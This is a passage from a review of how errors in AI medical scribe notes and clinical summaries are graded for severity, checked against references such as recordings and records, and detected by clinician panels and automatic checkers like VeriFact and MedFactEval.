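*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the audit by Fox and colleagues, reaches the opposite verdict on an invented example with almost the same structure. A patient has had chest pain for perhaps a year and has never had heart tests, so the doctor orders some. The note records "stable angina", a specific heart condition. The paper's instructions to its LLM judge are to accept reasonable inference but to flag this note, because a reader would think the diagnosis was confirmed. Under these instructions, a note is wrong if it would give a clinician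 a meaningfully different understanding from the one the transcript supports. By that test, the ulcer diagnosis looks like an error too.

Small differences in wording matter especially in psychiatry. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, point out that "denies suicidal ideation" implies that the clinician asked directly and the patient said no, while "does not endorse suicidal ideation" leaves open whether anyone asked. A scribe that swapped one for the other would change the evidence that a safety assessment took place.

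Roth and Ayers are also concerned about the mental status examination, the part of a psychiatric note that describes how the patient looked, moved, spoke and thought. Psychiatrists rarely say these observations aloud, so a scribe has to infer them. In one scenario they describe, a depressed patient moves very slowly but answers coherently. The scribe infers "normal psychomotor activity" from the answers and then writes an assessment to match. The mistake is more convincing because the two sections agree.

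*The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, from Abridge, another scribe vendor, offers a scheme with more intermediate categories. It separates reasonable inferences, which most clinicians would confidently make from the transcript alone, from questionable ones, which are plausible but so are the alternatives. Its example of a reasonable inference is writing "diabetes" when the conversation covers only metformin and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Even this could be wrong, since doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes, and Abridge concedes that clinicians may disagree about which inferences are reasonable.

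The looser rule is right about vocabulary. For diagnoses, it also needs to require that the draft be no more certain than the doctor was. "Possible peptic ulcer disease" would have passed. For denials, it should require that somebody asked the question. "Denies auditory hallucinations" is a fair translation of the psychiatrist's exchange, but it would be a fabrication if the only question had been "Anything else bothering you?" An audit could also count inferences separately instead of labeling each one "supported" or "hallucinated". Roth and Ayers want the note to show which statements the software inferred, and from what.

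### Grading severity

Most audits also grade how much an error matters. In Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians who were using an AI scribe in their own clinics assessed 356 of its notes and scored errors from 0 to 5.

| Scheme | Grades | What the grader asks |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues (CREOLA) | Major, minor | Could the error change the diagnosis or management if nobody corrected it? |
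| Fox and colleagues | Critical, supporting, peripheral | Would it plausibly change clinical action or safety, only make the record worse, or have no plausible consequence? |
| Abridge | Major, moderate, minimal | If nobody corrected it, would it probably damage care or risk substantial harm, possibly affect care, or make little or no difference? |
| Taylor and colleagues | 0 to 5 | How much could it harm the patient if nobody corrected it? |

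Abridge also considers how easily a clinician would notice the error. Two mistakes that Fox and colleagues found in their audit show why this is sensible. One note gave a patient's temperature as 13.7°C when the patient had said 37°C. Another gave an HbA1c of 7.0% when the patient had recalled about 7.7%. The temperature is much further from the truth, but no doctor would believe it. The HbA1c looks ordinary and makes the patient's diabetes seem better controlled than it is.

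CREOLA adds a second stage, adapted from safety standards for medical devices. The assessor first picks one of five consequence classes: minor, significant, considerable, major or catastrophic. The class depends on how severe the injury would be and whether it would affect one patient or several. For example, the death of one patient is major, and several deaths are catastrophic. A "major consequence" is different from a "major error". The assessor then estimates how often the error occurs, from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%), and a grid combines the class and the frequency into a risk score.

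The lost allergy answer shows how this works for an omission. Suppose the patient had told the doctor that he was allergic to penicillin.

1. The grader checks that the allergy does not appear anywhere else in the note.
2. The grader asks what the next doctor might do without it. That doctor might prescribe penicillin, so the error is major under CREOLA and critical under the audit's scheme.
3. A severe allergic reaction from which one patient soon recovers is a considerable consequence. If the patient could die, it is a major one.
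4. If 2 of 25 test notes had lost an allergy answer, the rate would be 8%, which is in the low band.
5. The grid combines the consequence with the low likelihood.

One of CREOLA's reviewers marked a missing "no allergies" as major. But if a patient said he had no allergies and the note left that out, the next doctor would probably just ask again, so "supporting" might be a fair grade.

Another note from the audit contained a fabrication. A patient with chest pain answered the question about allergies, and the answer is inaudible on the recording, yet the note listed a definite aspirin allergy.

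1. The recording supports no particular answer, so the entry is a fabrication, even if by luck it happens to be true.
2. Doctors give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, and this entry could lead them to withhold it. The error is major under CREOLA, and Fox and colleagues gave it their top grade, critical.
3. Withholding aspirin could contribute to one patient's death, which is a major consequence.
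4. The likelihood depends on what the assessor counts. Invented aspirin allergies are probably very rare, invented allergies of any kind less so, and invented facts about medicines more common still.
5. The narrowest category gives the lowest likelihood and so tends to give the lowest risk score, although the note is the same.

An assessor should define the categories before counting errors. The likelihood in CREOLA covers only the chance that an error appears in a draft, not the chance that the doctor corrects it or the chance that it injures someone if left uncorrected. Each CREOLA experiment used 25 notes, which is too few to place an error in the lowest likelihood band, because a single occurrence is already 4%.

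Reviewers tend to treat unsupported text as more serious than missing text. CREOLA's doctors graded 44% of hallucinations as major, but only 17% of omissions. The grades also vary with how the text is used. Hose and colleagues rated a quarter of the errors in chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions as having high clinical significance. They rated none of the errors in a scribe's notes that highly, although they rated nearly half as having moderate significance.

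### From potential harm to actual harm

All these grades describe potential harm. An error in a draft injures a patient only if the clinician misses it, a person or another program acts on it, and that action causes the injury. The invented aspirin allergy could be deadly, but a doctor might delete it, or a paramedic might ask the patient again. The audit by Fox and colleagues had no real patients, so nobody could have been harmed. The physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues treated real patients, but they also scored potential harm.

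There is less evidence from everyday use. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed user feedback about a scribe. About 15% of the safety-related comments concerned missing or inadequate accounts of discussions, such as the risks and benefits of surgery. A similar share concerned patients' histories, assessments and plans, including conditions that the patients did not have. These comments confirm that the kinds of errors found in tests also occur in practice. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because users choose what to report. Nor does a complaint about an invented condition establish that anyone was treated for it.

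A low number of injury complaints would not prove that AI scribes are safe. A wrong allergy in a patient's record may cause no harm until an emergency two years later, and by then the doctors may not know that a scribe wrote it.

Researchers can compare what happens to patients after visits with and without an AI scribe, without tracing each error. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* describes one such study. Patients received a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a referral to behavioural health care after 14% of visits with an ambient scribe, compared with 17% of visits with a human scribe or none. Differences between the patients could explain the gap, and the study did not trace it to mistakes in the notes. The researchers suggest that clinicians may become less active when software does the documentation.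 If so, an AI scribe could affect patients' care even when every sentence in its notes is correct.

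## What a clinical text is checked against

A checker can only identify errors in a draft by comparing it with a reference, which might be the recording of the visit, a transcript, the patient's record, a note that a clinician wrote, or a clinician's own judgement. Any of these can be wrong. The checker will miss a mistake that also appears in the reference, and will mark down an accurate draft if the reference is wrong.

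### Recordings, and why clinics delete them

A recording is the best reference for what people said. It can't confirm anything left unspoken, such as the look of a rash, and some words may be inaudible. It also preserves the speakers' mistakes, as when the interpreter in the study by Rabotin and colleagues said "burning" for an itchy throat.

Many clinics may not have the recording for long. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, most scribes delete the audio and transcript immediately after writing the note, so that no court can demand them. A newsletter is weak evidence of industry practice, and Alberta's health service keeps its recordings.

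Privacy is a more respectable reason to delete recordings. A recording contains much that a doctor would leave out of a note, such as a remark about a daughter's drinking or a phone call about another patient. The patient's voice can identify them even if someone removes the name. A thief who broke into the clinic's systems would get all of it. Patients may also be less frank if they know the clinic keeps the audio.

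Deleting the audio leaves the doctor's memory as the main check on what the patient said. If a note contains nothing about allergies, nobody can tell a week later whether the patient mentioned one. The hospital also can no longer measure the scribe's errors on real visits or run last month's visits through an updated model. Yet official guidance relies heavily on doctors to verify notes. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of such guidance, quotes the medical regulator in Manitoba, Canada, which requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters the record. A doctor who signs the day's notes in the evening, without the audio, has to do that largely from memory.

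A clinic could keep each recording until the doctor has signed the note and a short period for corrections has passed. It could also ask some patients for permission to keep their recordings longer for testing. Consultations with actors avoid the privacy problem, but they may be tidier than real ones.

### Transcripts that change the meaning

Most checks use a transcript because people can read it quickly and software can search it. But if the scribe wrote its draft from the same transcript, the two will share any mishearing. For example, if the transcript drops the word "not" from a patient's answer, a draft that reverses the answer will still match the transcript.

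Developers usually measure the quality of a transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

This gives every word the same weight, so losing "um" costs as much as losing "not".

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, tested how misleading word error rate (WER) can be. They mixed background noise at three volumes into 272 simulated consultations, about 52 hours of audio. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, transcribed every version, and a language model with fixed settings turned each transcript into a structured note. GPT-5.2 then compared each note with a list of facts that physicians had checked and scored it from 1 to 5. A note that scored 1 or 2 was considered unsafe, meaning it had at least one major error that could plausibly increase the risk to a patient.

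The quietest steady noise, from places such as offices, cafeterias and roads, raised the word error rate from 16.54% to 17.25% and the share of unsafe notes from 13.60% (37 of 272) to 27.21% (74 of 272). Even the quietest background speech made 67% of the notes unsafe.

A few wrong words can change the clinical meaning of a transcript. In one noisy transcript, "two hours" of pain became "two days". In another, a patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless was recorded as managing only three or four steps. A noisy transcript can also have the same word error rate as a clean one but have its errors in words that matter more clinically. Steady noise at the middle volume produced slightly fewer unsafe notes (25.74%) than at the quietest, and Jiang and colleagues think the effect of noise depends on which words it happens to cover.

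The exact doubling may not carry over to commercial products, since the experiment used one speech model, one language model and a judge that was itself a model. The comparison is otherwise fair because both sides use the same consultations. Even without added noise, 19% of transcripts had at least one clinical finding with a "no" missing or in the wrong place. Jiang and colleagues could detect these errors only because they took their list of facts from transcripts that people had made from the clean audio. If they had checked each note against the speech model's transcript, they would have missed many of the errors.

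Speech recognition can also add sentences that nobody spoke. The best-known evidence comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which tested an earlier version of Whisper on recordings from AphasiaBank, a collection built around people with a language disorder. Healthcare Brew (2024) reports that 187 of 13,140 ten-second segments (1.4%) contained invented text. About 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful. In one example from the paper, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript went on to describe him killing a number of people.

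Newer versions of Whisper still produce text when there is no speech to transcribe. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Whisper large-v3, the version Jiang and colleagues used, did this for 40.3% of clips without speech. The text was often a repeated acknowledgement or a phrase from film subtitles. Medical visits have many silences, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest. Not every scribe uses Whisper, but *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts and may have passed the fault on.

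A clinic that has the audio but no correct transcript can transcribe it with several speech models and have a person listen to the parts where the transcripts differ. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* explores this method, which would miss any mistake that all the models make.

### The patient's record

Reviewers usually check a discharge summary against the record of the hospital stay, which can work well. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) give an example in their paper on *VeriFact*, an automatic system for such checks. A model-written summary stated that doctors had put a man on a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse, but according to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure.

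But the record itself contains errors. Chung and colleagues list misdiagnosis, miscommunication and outdated text copied from earlier notes. Such copying is common; Fox and colleagues cite research in which 54% to 78% of the text in successive hospital notes was duplicated. A doctor may also correct a mistake in a later note, but the earlier note stays in the record, where a checker can count it as support for the mistake.

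The record also has gaps. A new patient's history may be at another hospital. When Chung and colleagues checked summaries that doctors had written, many statements had no support in the available notes. Those statements could well have been true, because the doctors had talked to the patient and to colleagues, and had read notes from other wards that the research database did not include. The gap is even larger for a visit note, because the record was written before the visit and can't be used to confirm new details, such as that the patient's knee pain began on Tuesday.

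### Notes that clinicians wrote

Researchers often score a model's note by how closely it matches a clinician's note on the same consultation. They then have to assume that the clinician's note is right.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this assumption on two public collections. PriMock57 contains British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and ACI-Bench contains simulated American visits. An AI auditor compared 98 of the clinicians' notes with the transcripts of the same visits. It looked for material discrepancies, meaning those that could change how a reader understood or managed the patient, and was told not to penalise valid paraphrase. The auditor found at least one material discrepancy in all 98 notes.

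| Material discrepancies | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the note | 310 | 185 |
| Fact recorded wrongly | 139 | 57 |
| Statement without support | 60 | 42 |
| Doubt turned into certainty | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |
| Mean per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |

In one case, a clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

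The strict rubric partly explains why every note failed. A single model applied it, and the researchers sell tools for evaluating AI. PriMock57's notes are also meant to be short summaries, so they leave out a lot, and a busy clinician may reasonably omit facts that the auditor counted as missing. But even without counting missing facts, the auditor found an average of 4.8 material discrepancies per note in PriMock57 and 3.0 in ACI-Bench. Even if the auditor was wrong about half of those, the notes would be a poor reference for checking other text.

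Scoring against that clinician's note would penalize a scribe for recording the contusion as "possible" and reward it for repeating the clinician's mistake. It could also penalize a draft for including a correct fact that the clinician had left out.

### Lists of facts

The researchers built their own reference by listing what each consultation had established. The creators of PriMock57 had proposed checklists for similar reasons in 2022, after experts disagreed substantially about the quality of generated notes. The newer lists came mostly from models:

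1. A model read the transcript, without seeing any note, and listed the facts that a complete note should contain. It had to attach a word-for-word quotation of at most 25 words to each fact.
2. Three further model checks looked for facts that the transcript did not support, for trivial or missing items, and for anything that could not have come from the transcript.
3. The model revised a list with serious problems once. If the problems remained, the researchers dropped the list, apart from a few cases in which they could simply delete a disputed item.

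The researchers tested the method on 30 consultations they had written, along with their own lists of facts. Three of the lists the method produced failed the checks. The other 27 included 646 of the 650 facts on the researchers' corresponding lists. The method also found 13 important facts that the researchers' lists had missed, mostly safety advice and relevant denials.

Real recordings were harder. On PriMock57, the first version of the instructions failed on 19 of 57 consultations, partly because the model recorded garbled speech as definite fact. After several corrections, including a rule that anything ambiguous in the transcript must stay ambiguous in the list, the instructions failed on only four.

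The lists were also too long, averaging 42 facts where the human ones averaged 24. Using them in full would have made a scribe seem to omit a great deal, so the researchers had a model separate background detail from the core facts, without which a competent clinician would consider the note deficient. Keeping only the core facts brought the averages down to between 25 and 33, depending on the collection.

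A fact list makes it much easier to see why a draft lost marks, since each fact has a quotation beside it. But every fault in the transcript still carries over into the list, and someone has to decide which facts are core.

### How often clinicians agree

That decision, like many others in checking a note, depends on clinical judgement, and clinicians' judgements differ. Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians label 13,290 statements from the hospital summaries of 100 patients. Three clinicians independently compared each statement with the patient's record and marked it as supported, not supported or not addressed. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label.

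| Statements taken from | Agreement on all statements | Agreement where at least one clinician chose "not supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries, as single claims | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Model-written summaries, as whole sentences | 84.7% | 31.4% |
| Doctor-written summaries, as single claims | 73.3% | 33.2% |
| Doctor-written summaries, as whole sentences | 66.6% | 32.1% |

Agreement reached 88.5% at its highest, but most of those statements were plainly supported and therefore easy to judge. The last column excludes every statement that all three clinicians accepted, so agreement was bound to be lower there, but a third is still very low. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so figures close to 33% suggest that they usually split this way when at least one of them thought a statement was wrong.

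Clinicians also disagree when software has pointed to the possible error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* summarises a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether an automatic checker's flags were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance, as kappa does, but is less affected when most answers are the same. Fox and colleagues conclude that there was no human consensus to treat as the truth.

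In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians at Ghent University Hospital and other Flemish practices assessed GPT-4o's summaries of 30 discharge letters. They answered 61 questions about the layout of each summary and 33 about its content. Two measures of their agreement seem to contradict each other. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, which is low, but the intraclass correlation coefficient, a measure of how consistently a group of raters distinguishes the things it rates, was 0.945 out of a possible 1.

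Both can be right because the kappa compares two individuals, while the 0.945 appears to describe the average answer of all 31. Personal quirks largely cancel out in an average, so a second panel of 31 would probably reach much the same averages. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the effect:

reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of clinicians and r is the reliability of one clinician. With n = 31 and r = 0.36, the result is 11.16 ÷ 11.8, or 0.946. A kappa only approximates r, but the match is very close.

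Deschepper attributes the combination of a low kappa and a high intraclass coefficient to lopsided answers. The clinicians answered yes to 88% of the layout questions, which makes chance agreement high and lowers kappa. The intraclass coefficient can stay high because it depends on how much the items differ from one another. The lopsided answers probably contributed, but the content questions had more varied answers and their coefficient was still 0.908. Individual agreement on whether a content item was correct was 0.24, which the formula converts to 0.907.

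A hospital with one or two reviewers should therefore expect a value much closer to 0.36 than to 0.945. With three reviewers, the formula gives 0.63.

More reviewers won't help if the question is unclear. The medication section had the lowest agreement on content, partly because the clinicians interpreted the instruction "show temporary medication" differently. One letter listed vitamin D on admission but not in the discharge medication. The summary called it "unchanged", which some clinicians marked as a hallucination and others accepted.

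### Scoring the note as a whole

Some studies ask clinicians to score the whole note rather than individual statements. They usually use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), on which raters score nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 45. According to NEJM Clinician, a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration used a modified version to compare 11 scribes.

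The scale is quick to use, but raters may not agree on it at all. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 220 emergency department notes, each rated twice. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.07, so one rater's score was almost no help in predicting the other's. Suki's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* points out that the original validation in 2012 used nine hospital notes from three patients' charts. Suki tried the scale on 84 pairs of notes and found its raters unreliable even on accuracy. Suki sells a scribe, so it has an interest in discrediting a test of its product, but the 2017 study also found poor agreement between raters.

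Averages over many ratings can still separate two products. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial with 18 emergency physicians in which Microsoft's DAX scored 39 and Abridge 36.5, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Readers can't tell from the totals whether either product got a dose wrong. A clear, thorough note containing a tenfold overdose might lose four points for accuracy and still score 41.

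### Making a reference usable

Chung and colleagues had three clinicians label each statement and used the majority label as the reference. For 478 statements, all three clinicians chose different labels, so two more doctors labelled them. If those two disagreed on a statement, a third doctor joined them and they discussed it until they agreed.

Majority voting works better for matters of opinion than for finding evidence. Two reviewers might accept a drug dose while the third finds an entry, deep in a long record, showing that a doctor had halved it. The majority would then be wrong, but if each reviewer has to quote the passage behind a decision, the other two can read the entry and change their minds. It would therefore be sensible to discuss every disagreement about a dangerous error, including the two-to-one splits that a vote would settle.

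Written instructions also help graders agree. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two models graded how serious errors would be without agreed definitions, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.18. A different pair of models, using a written rubric with examples, reached 0.66. The second test also used a larger set of errors, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement.

Reviewers also need a way to record that they cannot tell whether a statement is correct. The summary of the man with septic shock included a statement that he had been vomiting, which was not in the notes the system retrieved. A reviewer who can only choose "right" or "wrong" has to guess. With the label "not addressed", the reviewer can show that somebody should look elsewhere or ask the patient. The same label applies when an answer about allergies is inaudible on the recording.

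An agreed label can make a contested statement look certain. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the public version of the dataset, includes each clinician's label as well as the final one. Anyone testing a checker on it can therefore see whether the checker fails on statements that every clinician judged the same way, or only on those they disagreed about.

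## Automatic checks of what a text says

Software can compare a draft with a reference much faster than a person can. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study in which a judge scored each summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds. Its scores were close to those of physicians, who took about ten minutes. But a score for a whole summary doesn't show a doctor which sentence to correct, and the simplest scores barely distinguish a correct sentence from its opposite.

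### Counting shared words

ROUGE is a family of scores that measure how much wording a draft shares with a reference text, such as a clinician's note on the same visit. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

precision = shared words ÷ words in the draft

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "The patient reports no chest pain".

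| Draft | Shared words | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient reports chest pain | 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| He denies any pain in his chest | 2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The first draft matches the reference except that it omits "no", which reverses the patient's answer, but it scores 0.91. The second draft is correct but scores 0.31.

Later scores such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of what words mean in context, so they handle paraphrase better. They are still poor at finding errors. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely various scores tracked the number of errors in notes that language models had written from consultations. The correlation was 0.12 for ROUGE-1 and 0.16 for BERTScore, where 1 would be perfect.

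### Checking one statement at a time

A more useful approach is to split the draft into separate statements and look for evidence for each. VeriFact, the system that Chung and colleagues built for hospital summaries, does this in five steps:

1. A language model rewrites the summary as short statements that each make one claim, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease".
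2. The model splits the notes in the patient's record in the same way. The software stores the results in a database as facts, along with the date and type of the note each came from.
3. For each statement, the software retrieves the facts closest to it in wording and meaning. A second model ranks them by relevance, and up to 50 go forward.
4. An LLM judge compares the statement with those facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and writes a reason.
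5. The software reports the share of statements with each label and lists the verdicts and reasons.

The summary for the man with septic shock contained 30 statements. VeriFact labelled 27 as supported, two as not supported and one as not addressed. One of the three gave the wrong reason for his breathing tube. Another was that he had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The retrieved facts described extensive heart problems but did not mention cardiomyopathy. A doctor who trusted the labels would have to look up only three of the 30 statements.

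Splitting a summary into separate claims can create errors that were not in the summary. For example, one sentence listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had not found. From this sentence, the model produced the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, but a heart ultrasound cannot detect such an infection.

Retrieval matters even more. With one group of settings, Chung and colleagues found that VeriFact's labels for single claims matched the clinicians' in 70.9% of cases when the judge received five facts, and in 88.8% when it received 50. Their hardware limited them to 50 facts, and the results were still improving at that point. If the entry recording that a patient's dose was halved ranks 51st, the judge doesn't receive it and may approve a claim that gives the old dose.

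### What 93% agreement can hide

NEJM AI published the VeriFact study online in December 2025. The final dataset has 13,070 statements from the summaries of 100 patients, slightly fewer than an earlier version had. According to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*, VeriFact agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements.

The earlier version of the paper reported a similar figure, 92.7%, for whole sentences from model-written summaries. Chung and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings on the same sentences, and this was the best result, so a hospital with new patients should expect slightly less. They compare the result with the 88.5% agreement between pairs of clinicians and suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task. The comparison gives VeriFact an advantage, because its labels only had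 to match the clinicians' majority, while every disagreement between two individual clinicians lowered the 88.5% figure.

A bigger problem is that most statements in a model-written summary are supported, so a checker can agree with clinicians most of the time and still miss most errors. Suppose 900 of 1,000 statements are supported and 100 are not:

| Checker | Unsupported statements flagged | Supported statements flagged | Agreement | Macro F1 |
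|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90.0% | 0.47 |
| Rarely flags anything | 40 of 100 | 8 of 900 | 93.2% | 0.75 |
| Flags more readily | 95 of 100 | 63 of 900 | 93.2% | 0.85 |

The second and third checkers have the same agreement, but one misses 60 errors and the other misses five. Macro F1 separates them because it averages the F1 scores of each label, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) warns that accuracy and macro F1 can differ by up to 20 points for the same model when one label dominates.

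VeriFact's results on summaries written by doctors suggest that its agreement with clinicians depends heavily on how many of the statements are supported. Many statements in these summaries had no support in the available notes, and VeriFact's best agreement with clinicians was 64.9% for single claims and 66.8% for sentences. Much of the disagreement arose because VeriFact tended to choose "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". Merging these two negative labels raised the best figures to about 79%.

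Newer judges do fairly well on a harder mix of statements. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested three models on 129 expert-labelled statements about health research, of which only 54 were supported. The best, GPT-5.4 mini, had a macro F1 of 0.837. The statements were about published research, so the result may not hold for hospital records, which contain abbreviations and contradictions.

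A high detection rate can also come with many false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested four versions of a system that answers questions from heart guidelines. An automatic checker flagged 141 to 157 statements per version, but an audit found that only 44.7% to 50.6% of the flags were true hallucinations. The others came from mistakes by the checker, differences between sources and mismatched versions of a guideline.

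### A vote on facts chosen beforehand

VeriFact gives a patient's age the same weight as the dose of a blood thinner. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) instead checks for facts that clinicians have chosen as important. For each of 30 hospital patients, senior physicians chose three facts that a good discharge summary must include, such as a new diagnosis, a change of treatment or an appointment to remove a skin cancer. Ten language models then voted on whether a summary included each fact and, separately, whether it contradicted the fact.

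The models look for missing facts in the first vote and check the summary's statements in the second. In one case, a patient had switched from one blood thinner, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban. The models flagged the summary because it described this as starting apixaban. A doctor who read that summary would not know that the patient had already been taking a blood thinner, or that the first one might have failed.

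Grolleau and colleagues compared the first vote with the majority opinion of seven physicians, using kappa to measure agreement. For 30 summaries by GPT-4o, the models' agreement with the majority was 0.81, while a single physician's agreement with the other six averaged 0.67. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.29, so the models did about as well as one physician or better. For 30 summaries by DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.02. The physicians judged whether facts were present, so these figures don't measure how well the models found contradictions.

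The method checks only three facts per patient, which leaves most of a summary unchecked. A summary could include all three facts and an invented aspirin allergy and still get full marks, unless a physician had chosen the patient's allergies as one of the facts. A physician also has to choose the facts for each new patient, so the method is practical for comparing models on a fixed set of cases but much less practical for checking every summary a hospital produces.

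### Comparing values by rule

A computer doesn't need a language model to find that 1.2 and 2.1 are different numbers. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built a checker that applies fixed rules. It breaks each statement into a subject, an attribute, a value and a time, such as metoprolol, dosage, 50 mg daily, on discharge. It does the same to the patient's record, finds the closest match and applies its rules to the pair. A statement has to pass all of them:

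- Numbers: a blood test result of 1.2 fails if the record has 2.1 for the same test at the same time.
- Negation: "no evidence of pneumonia" fails if the record describes treatment for pneumonia.
- Order: "fever resolved before discharge" fails if the record has the fever lasting until discharge.
- Incompatible states: a patient can't be forbidden food and eating normally at the same time.
- Implication: if the summary mentions pneumonia, it should also mention antibiotics.

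A sixth rule looks for important facts that the summary leaves out.

A rule-based check always gives the same verdict on the same input, and a doctor can read the rule that a statement failed. But rules can also flag correct statements. A rule that pneumonia must be treated with antibiotics would wrongly flag a patient with viral pneumonia who didn't need them. A rule that compares numbers would treat "0.5 g" and "500 mg" as different doses unless the software converted the units first.

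Zeba and colleagues tested the checker on 3,786 statements from 104 model-written discharge summaries. They report how many statements of each kind passed, and the numbers flagged follow from their other figures:

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the record | 2,340 | 502 | 2,842 |
| Not supported | 288 | 656 | 944 |

The 89% precision and 82% recall reported in the paper's abstract measure how well the checker recognised supported statements. It caught 69.5% of unsupported statements and missed the other 288, nearly three per summary. It also wrongly flagged 17.7% of supported statements. Its overall accuracy was 79.1%, compared with the 75.1% that approving every statement would have achieved.

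Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. Two clinicians judged 97 of the 104 summaries consistent with the records, although a quarter of the statements were supposedly unsupported. The paper also reports that removing any one rule made the checker recognise fewer of the supported statements. But if a statement has to pass every rule, removing one can't reduce the number that pass. The test therefore doesn't show how much each rule contributes.

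*DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with a database search. The model turns a claim such as "patient was given a vasodilator" into a query that looks in the patient's medication table for any drug that a medical reference lists as a vasodilator. The search is exact, but the model can write the wrong query.

Rules and queries work best when the reference is a list of values, such as the medicines a hospital has ordered. They are less suited to a visit note, where the only evidence of a new dose may be what the doctor said.

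### Artificial and natural errors

Natural errors are rare and take a long time to find, so researchers often create artificial ones to test a checker. BN and colleagues at Amazon compared the two kinds. They took notes from the simulated visits in ACI-Bench and had a language model remove chosen facts from the transcripts. If it removed every mention of knee pain from a transcript, the knee pain in the note became a fabrication. Medical scribes checked all 570 edited transcripts and corrected 428 lines.

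To get natural errors, BN and colleagues had four models write notes from the visits, and scribes marked the mistakes. The table gives the correlation between each checker's output and the number of errors. The last column includes only errors in serious categories such as diagnoses, symptoms and treatment plans.

| Checker | Artificial errors | Natural errors | Serious natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
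| FENICE, a general-purpose checker of summaries | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| A language model told to count the errors | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| A language model that lists the facts in the note and the transcript, then matches them | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

FENICE did best on artificial errors but was almost useless on natural ones, so a vendor that tested it only on edited transcripts would have chosen the wrong checker.

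The artificial errors were probably easier to detect because the transcript no longer contained anything about the removed fact. Natural errors often distort something the transcript does contain. In the splint consultation, for example, a checker would find the words "thumb spica" in the transcript and have to notice that the clinician took them back. The scribes also marked misunderstandings and inferences as errors, and removing facts from a transcript can't produce many of those.

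Matching lists of facts carried over to natural errors much better, although BN and colleagues had developed that method using only artificial ones. Artificial errors can therefore be useful for building a checker, as long as someone then tests it on natural errors. Even so, the correlation was only 0.36, so the checker's counts accounted for about 13% of the variation in the number of errors (0.36 squared), which is far too little to pick out the worst notes reliably.

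### Where judges and physicians differ

The clearest comparison between LLM judges and a physician comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which tested two judges on replies that a model had drafted to patients' messages to Stanford's clinics. One judge received the patient's message, the draft and information from the record. The other also received up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies. Both judges checked the drafts against a list of 59 error types, and a physician then reviewed 100 of the drafts against the same list.

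| Drafts with | First judge | Second judge, with past replies | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one error | 43 | 36 | 57 |
| An error of clinical reasoning | 43 | 36 | 54 |
| A problem of communication or readability | 37 | 32 | 16 |
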